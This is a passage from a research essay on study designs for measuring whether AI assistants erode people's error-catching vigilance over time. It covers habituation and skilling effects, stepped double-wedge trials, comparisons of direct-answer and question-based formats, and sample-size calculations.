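Two players, whom the researchers picked as extreme cases, show how differently people used the assistant. One opened with "Where?!" and then wrote "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This player won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, then averaged 24 discs playing alone. The other asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, and never asked for a move. That player lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, but averaged 36 playing alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

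The second player called the coach unhelpful and said it should have given the best move along with a general strategy. People judge an assistant by how much it helps with the current task, and direct answers do help with that. Players who asked for more moves finished the assisted game with more discs. The benefit of working something out may appear only later, when people don't connect it with the assistant's help.

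People who want to learn from an assistant may still let it do the work. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent on AI agreed more strongly than the others that they used it to improve their abilities. Yet participants associated dependence with handing over work and with fading abilities. The survey measured these perceptions and did not test anyone's abilities.

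How much a format could help outside an experiment depends on how many people use it and how much they gain. Suppose an assistant that asks questions raises a person's catch rate from 40% to 55%. If everyone has to use it, the average catch rate rises by 15 points. If only a fifth of people choose it and they gain just as much, the average rises by 3 points. If that fifth are careful people who already catch 60% of errors and gain only 5 points, the average rises by 1 point.

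Making questions the default would reach more people, but only if they put up with them. In the Othello experiment, simply asking for the next move usually ended the coaching, and Maier and colleagues cite evidence that people get around restrictions when another assistant will just answer. The man with the blood-pressure tablets could do the same. He would have the five-minute conversation instead of the half-minute one only if he wanted it that evening, with the supplement already in his hand and the quick answer looking just as good.

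## Study designs that can show decline over time

Researchers have run hundreds of trials of AI assistance, but few could have detected a gradual loss of vigilance. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Maggie Wang and Mike Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials that compared decisions with and without an assistant. In every trial, some people used the assistant more than once. Only 51 of the trials examined whether its effect changed with use or lingered after its removal. (An AI tool did the first reading, and Wang changed its answer on this point for 36 trials, so the exact count is partly a matter of judgement.)

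In a typical trial, one group has an assistant throughout, another has none, and researchers compare the groups' averages. If people checked the assistant carefully in the first week and hardly at all in the eighth, the average would not show this decline.

### Four effects of one assistant

Y(past, now) is the average result in a given week, depending on whether people had assistance before and whether they have it now. A means assistance and 0 means none. Suppose the result is how often people decide correctly on cases where the assistant is wrong. Researchers can score unassisted people on the same cases by running the assistant in the background and recording what it would have recommended. The figures in this table are invented.

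| | Assistant now | No assistant now |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant in all earlier weeks | Y(A, A) = 35% | Y(A, 0) = 55% |
| No assistant before | Y(0, A) = 50% | Y(0, 0) = 60% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each the difference between two of these averages.

| Effect | What it compares | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate (δ) | First use of the assistant with never having had it | Y(0, A) − Y(0, 0) | −10 points |
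| Habituation (Δ) | Long use with first use | Y(A, A) − Y(0, A) | −15 points |
| Global (τ) | Long use with never having had it | Y(A, A) − Y(0, 0) | −25 points |
| Skilling (λ) | Losing the assistant after long use with never having had it | Y(A, 0) − Y(0, 0) | −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the first-use average cancels:

δ + Δ = [Y(0, A) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(A, A) − Y(0, A)] = Y(A, A) − Y(0, 0) = τ.

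A trial that reports only the global effect would find a loss of 25 points here, but could not show that 10 of those points were there on the first day and 15 developed with use. The distinction matters because a loss on first use calls for a better interface or some training, while a loss that grows calls for something that keeps people checking.

Overall accuracy can leave the cause of a habituation effect unclear. If an assistant helps at first but less later, people may have started to accept everything it recommends or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Measuring people's accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations would be more direct, since blind acceptance lowers accuracy when the recommendation is wrong and ignoring the assistant lowers it when the recommendation is right.

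A negative skilling effect can appear without any loss of skill, so Wang and Baiocchi go slightly too far in taking it as a sign of "deskilling". The people who never have the assistant spend the same weeks making the same decisions alone, which gives them practice. In the example, the 5-point gap could mean that assisted people got worse, or that they stayed the same while the others improved.

### The stepped double wedge

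To estimate all four effects, a trial needs people in all four situations in the same week. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" design achieves this by randomly choosing when each person gains or loses the assistant. The staggered starts come from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), which addresses effects that fade as people get used to something, such as repeated mailings from a promotional campaign. Wang and Baiocchi added staggered stops and two groups that never switch.

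The table shows a four-week version, where A marks weeks with the assistant. The last column uses their formula to divide 200 people into groups, which minimises the error in the four estimates under the least favourable conditions.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | A | A | A | A | 30 |
| Never assisted | – | – | – | – | 36 |
| Start in week 2 | – | A | A | A | 24 |
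| Start in week 3 | – | – | A | A | 25 |
| Start in week 4 | – | – | – | A | 29 |
| Stop after week 1 | A | – | – | – | 17 |
| Stop after week 2 | A | A | – | – | 18 |
| Stop after week 3 | A | A | A | – | 21 |

In week 4, the habituation effect is the difference between the 29 people who have just started using the assistant and the 30 who have always had it. The skilling effect is the difference between the 21 people who have just lost the assistant and the 36 who never had it. Because every comparison is made within one week, a change that affects everyone, such as harder cases or a busy season, cannot be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. The colonoscopy study in Poland did not have this safeguard.

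The wedge has a smaller sample for each comparison. In a simple trial with two groups of 100, all 200 people contribute to the global effect every week. In the wedge, 159 contribute in week 2 and only 66 in week 4. The estimate of the skilling effect in week 4 uses 57 people in unequal groups, so its margin of error is about twice as wide as in a trial that used all 200 people for that comparison. The wedge would need about 750 people to match that trial's precision.

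Wang and Baiocchi's estimates include people who lose the assistant, but only for their first week without it. If researchers kept testing these people, they could also see whether performance recovers. This matters because someone may do badly in that first week simply out of annoyance.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a simpler version for workplaces. Teams receive a checking tool in random order, and researchers regularly take it away for a test with known errors. Employers may accept this design more readily because every team eventually gets the tool. But once the last team has it, no team without the tool remains for comparison, so the evidence is weakest for the effects of the longest use. Gan and Gan also suggest randomly giving some teams extra training to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline.

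### Why switching case by case misleads

Of the 274 trials, 52 randomised individual decisions, so the same person had the assistant for some cases and not for others. This is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison. But if past use changes people, these trials have no habitual users to compare with newcomers, because every participant uses the assistant for some of the cases.

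In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a trial that shows the assistant on a random half of cases detects only half of the growth in people's willingness to accept wrong answers. Suppose people agree with the assistant 70% of the time on first use and 90% after long, constant use, whether or not it is right. In the trial, their exposure settles at half the full amount, so they agree about 80% of the time.

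The same trial also underestimates how much the assistant improves overall accuracy. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, habitual users are right (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 74% of the time, while the people in the trial are right 68% of the time. Overall accuracy can therefore make growing deference look like an improvement, which is another reason to count the assistant's wrong answers separately.

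This model assumes that past use does not affect what people do without the assistant. If it does, the unassisted cases are misleading as well, because they come from people who were using the assistant an hour earlier. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, likewise treat an experiment's design as something that can change its participants' biases.

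In a small trial, the case-by-case design may still estimate the global effect better despite its bias, because the wedge is so much noisier. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, the wedge had the smaller typical error from about 175 people upwards when agreement grew by up to 20 points with use, as in the example. That threshold rose to about 830 people when agreement grew by up to 10 points, and to nearly 3,700 at 5 points. The median trial in their review had 89 people. But the case-by-case design cannot separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects at any sample size without strong assumptions about how people change.

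### Comparing two formats

Wang and Baiocchi consider one assistant that gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout. The extension to two formats below is not in their paper, but it requires only subtraction.

Let D stand for direct answers and S for deliberation-supporting help. Each format has its own skilling effect:

λ(D) = Y(D, 0) − Y(0, 0) and λ(S) = Y(S, 0) − Y(0, 0).

Subtracting one from the other removes the never-assisted group:

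λ(D) − λ(S) = Y(D, 0) − Y(S, 0).

The difference between the skilling effects is the average unaided result after direct answers minus the average unaided result after deliberation support. A negative value means people do worse after direct answers than after deliberation support. Researchers who only want to know which format leaves people better off can drop the never-assisted group and put more people in the other two.

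Researchers need a group that works alone to interpret a difference between the two kinds of assistance. Suppose people catch 50% of errors after getting direct answers and 60% after answering questions. If people who worked alone catch 60%, direct answers made people worse at catching errors. If people who worked alone catch 50%, direct answers did no harm, and answering questions made people better at catching them.

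Habituation does not simplify in the same way, because the two groups have different help in front of them at the time of the test:

Δ(D) − Δ(S) = [Y(D, D) − Y(0, D)] − [Y(S, S) − Y(0, S)].

To compare decline between the two formats, researchers need a separate group of first-time users for each format, as well as the long-term users. Without the first-time groups, they might find that long-term users of direct answers accept more wrong answers than long-term users of a questioning assistant, but that difference could have been just as large on the first day. Most of the experiments with the assistant present found differences of this kind after minutes of use. With equal groups and equally variable results, comparing all four averages takes four times as many people in total as comparing two averages with the same precision.

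A full double wedge for two formats over four weeks would have 15 groups. A trial focused on the end of the exposure period can use far fewer.

### The same assistant for everyone

In an aided probe, everyone should use the same assistant, C, so that the effects of past format are not mixed up with those of present format. The comparison is then Y(D, C) − Y(S, C). Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, recommends the general approach of randomising the earlier arrangement and then putting everyone under the same rules.

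Whichever format the common assistant uses will be more familiar to one group. Direct answers seem the best choice, because most people will meet them elsewhere. They also let the probe test Kubsch's worry about a walled garden, where people check well only while the interface requires it. People who have spent two months answering an assistant's questions now get a plain verdict, which they can accept without checking. A larger study could randomly give half of each group a questioning assistant in the probe instead, which would show whether the effect of the earlier assistance depends on the format used in the probe.

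The assistance must also have the same error rate for every participant, because the error rate can affect how many failures people detect. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more of an automated aid's failures when the aid was less reliable, though they still detected fewer than people doing the task by hand.

A short test with AI assistance can reveal how much wrong suggestions reduce accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists correctly rated 82% and 46%, respectively.

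An experiment on past formats should probably leave out the run of correct suggestions, because it would give both groups the same new reason to trust the assistant and could erase a difference that months of use had created. For the same reason, a few of the errors should come early in the probe, before people have adjusted to the new assistant.

### Past practice and present access

Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* turns these ideas into a study protocol for fact-checking, built around two comparisons. The "Epistemic Transfer Effect" is how much the condition people were previously assigned to changes their later judgments of new claims, when nobody has the AI. The Tool-Removal Cost, described earlier, is how much having the AI now changes judgments among people who were previously assigned to the same condition.

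In the notation above, the transfer effect between two formats is the difference between their skilling effects, Y(D, 0) − Y(S, 0), measured after a delay. The Tool-Removal Cost for direct answers is Y(D, D) − Y(D, 0). This equals the global effect minus the skilling effect, so it cannot measure lost skill on its own.

Trattner proposes four groups. Three match those in the 552-person experiment described earlier: answer-first, evidence-first, and practice with sources but no AI. The fourth spends the same amount of time on an unrelated task. Comparing the AI groups with the fourth group shows whether they learned anything, and comparing them with the unaided group shows how much AI practice helped or hurt them relative to working alone. Churina and colleagues, who had similar comparison groups, did not reveal the answers when they debriefed participants after the first session, so the debriefing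 could not have taught anyone whether a claim repeated in the second session was true.

After practice, people in the AI groups judge some claims with the tool and others without it, assigned at random. Then, 7 to 14 days later, everyone is tested on new claims without the AI. Because the first test gives people extra practice that differs between groups, Trattner suggests that a random part of every group should skip it. Heydari makes the same point about any test of unaided ability, which takes time and gives people practice.

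The 552-person experiment did not randomize when people in its AI groups had access to the tool. They all judged four claims with it and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 89% to 69% in the answer-first group and from 92% to 64% in the evidence-first group. The larger drop in the evidence-first group could mean that it depended more on the tool, but the unaided claims always came last, so fatigue and practice could have contributed to both drops and to the difference between them.

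Trattner also insists that failing to find a difference does not show that two formats are equivalent, a distinction many studies blur. To show equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, called the equivalence margin, and may claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction. The 552-person experiment used a margin of 5 percentage points for its delayed test and could establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

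Trattner uses the term "verification on loan" for cases where access to a tool clearly helps people at the time, but their later unaided judgment is equivalent to that of people who practised some other way. They may still have learned something, because the term only compares them with that other group.

### When the comparison group moves

A study that follows people for months has to explain changes in a gap as well as the gap itself. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, introduces the "residual human state" for this purpose. It means whatever a person carries forward from one history of AI use, such as skill, trust or a bias, compared with what they would carry forward from a different history. Both histories continue after the AI has gone, so

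change in the gap = change in the AI group − change in the comparison group.

In the experiment on myths about psychology, the gap between the group that received the correction and the group that chatted about something else shrank, but about three-fifths of the shrinkage came from a change in the second group. Attributing all of it to the correction wearing off would overstate how much the correction faded by more than twofold.

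Dropout makes the split less certain. If people who left the unrelated-chat group within two months held beliefs 30 points higher than the analysis assumed, that group's share of the change would fall from 62% to 39–54%, depending on the method.

The gap between two scores can also widen while both fall. Heydari gives an example in which people score 90 with an AI and 80 without it, and some time later score 85 and 70. The advantage of using the AI has grown from 10 points to 15, but only because unaided performance fell faster. A study of two formats should therefore report each group's scores at every test, along with the difference.

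Pre-and-post scores alone are not enough to show decline, which was the weakness of the four-week news study. Even with a comparison group, scores may fall only because the later test was harder. Giving different people the same sets of claims in different orders evens out the difficulty between the earlier and later tests.

### How many people such a study needs

Suppose people catch 50% of planted errors after one format and 40% after the other. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the conventional 5% threshold, gives

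(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

independent judgments per group. If each person judges one planted error, that means 384 people per group.

If each person judges ten errors, the study needs fewer people, but still more than 38 per group, because some people are more careful than others and so each person's judgments tend to be similar. If the correlation between any two of a person's judgments is 0.1, ten judgments provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 5.3, independent ones. The study then needs about 73 people per group.

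| Errors per person | People per group, correlation 0.1 | People per group, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 5 | 108 | 169 |
| 10 | 73 | 142 |
| 20 | 56 | 129 |

Increasing the number of errors in a test from one to ten helps a great deal, but increasing it from ten to twenty helps little. Adding errors also makes the test longer and more tiring, or makes errors unnaturally common.

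Smaller differences are much harder to detect. A study needs about 300 people per group to distinguish 50% from 45%, assuming ten errors per person and a correlation of 0.1.

These figures cover only the catch rate. To show that d′ differs, a study must also estimate false alarms, which adds uncertainty. With 20 correct claims per person, a 10% false-alarm rate in both groups and the same correlation, a study needs roughly 180 people per group instead of 73 to detect the change in d′ that corresponds to a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%. This is a cautious estimate because it ignores the tendency of suspicious people to have both more catches and more false alarms.

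Tracking one person's decline is harder still. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is as large as the difference in the previous example. Increasing the number of correct cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. Few employees will agree to review 500 cases several times a year, so repeated tests are more useful for tracking groups than individuals.

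The simple formula also treats the errors as interchangeable. If everyone sees the same ten errors, and a format matters a lot for two of them, the result may not hold for other errors. Drawing each person's ten from a larger pool helps. Trattner recommends simulating the whole experiment, with variation in both people and claims, instead of relying on a standard sample size.

### An example experiment

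This design combines these elements to compare the two formats on health claims. People judge ten claims per session, twice a week for eight weeks, for a total of 160. The assistants are fixed versions that do not learn from the user.

| Group | What people get for each claim | People who finish |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Verdict, explanation and sources, on screen for as long as the questions take on average | 325 |
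| Deliberation support | Questions and the same evidence, with no verdict | 325 |
| Direct answers at normal speed | As in the first group, but people move on when they like | 100 |
| Unaided practice | The same sources and no AI | 100 |
| No practice | An unrelated task of the same length | 100 |
| Late start, direct answers | The unrelated task for six weeks, then as in the first group | 100 |
| Late start, deliberation support | The unrelated task for six weeks, then as in the second group | 100 |

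Both assistants are wrong about the same 16 claims, and for the same reasons. For example, if the direct assistant calls a supplement safe because it has misreported a trial, the questioning assistant presents the same misreported trial as evidence. The sources on the screen contain the correct result, so a careful reader in either group can catch the mistake. Matching the errors matters more than matching the wording, because a group that sees fewer errors has better reason to trust its assistant.

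Matching time makes the first group's experience somewhat artificial, because few people would keep looking at an answer for several minutes. The normal-speed group shows whether this matters. The late starters have two weeks of exposure and finish on the same day as everyone else, so they show whether the difference between the formats grows with use. With 100 people in each of those groups, the experiment would detect only a large change.

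A week after the last session, everyone takes two tests on new claims, three days apart and in random order. In one, they judge claims from web pages without an AI. In the other, they get direct answers from an assistant with an unfamiliar name. Each test contains 10 wrong items and 20 right ones, and half of the errors are of a kind that did not appear during the eight weeks. Nobody learns their score. Everyone takes another pair of tests after two months. The researchers name the first aided test as the main one in advance, so that they cannot later choose the most favourable of the four results.

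The man with the blood-pressure tablets could be harmed in such an experiment if he acted on a planted error. Researchers should therefore use claims that people can safely be wrong about for a few weeks, and give everyone the correct answers at the end. Trattner warns against delaying a necessary correction just to avoid affecting the results.

The two main groups have 325 people each, which gives an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within a margin of 5 points on the catch rate if the formats do not differ. With 180 people each, the chance would be about 40%. The margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters, and researchers must make it before they see the data. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested several margins afterwards in the myth experiment and found equivalence at 7.5 points but not at 5. They gave neither result priority because the effect in question had been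 only 9.8 points.

If 60% of people stay to the end, the researchers must recruit about 1,900. Even 60% may be optimistic, since Churina and colleagues lost about 30% in ten days. The main analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they did every session or used another chatbot at home. It should also test how much the people who left would have to differ from those who stayed to change the conclusion. For example, the people who finish might catch 50% of errors in the deliberation group and 40% in the direct group. If the 40% who left the deliberation group would have caught only 35%, the average for that whole group is 44%, and its lead shrinks from 10 points to 4. This assumes that those who left the direct group resemble those who stayed.

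The table sets out how various results in the main test would bear on the claim that direct answers weaken later error detection more.

| Result in the main test | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| d′ is reliably lower after direct answers than after deliberation support | For |
| Catch rates and false-alarm rates are both equivalent within 5 points | Against |
| d′ is reliably higher after direct answers | Against |
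| Both formats leave people worse than unaided practice, and equivalent to each other | Against, although AI assistance itself did harm |
| After direct answers, people reject fewer wrong and fewer right items, with d′ unchanged | Neither; people became more trusting but no worse at telling right from wrong |
| d′ is lower after direct answers at normal speed but equivalent when time is matched | Neither; the extra time may be what protects people |
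| The interval includes both zero and a difference larger than 5 points | Neither; the study was too small |

If the direct-answer group is less vigilant later, the unaided test helps explain why. Missed practice is the likely cause if the group also does worse on web pages, while trust in the assistant is the likely cause if it does worse only with the assistant. The group without practice helps show whether vigilance declined or just failed to improve. If people who used direct answers for eight weeks do about as well as people who spent those weeks on an unrelated task, the direct answers taught them nothing, but there is no sign that they reduced vigilance.
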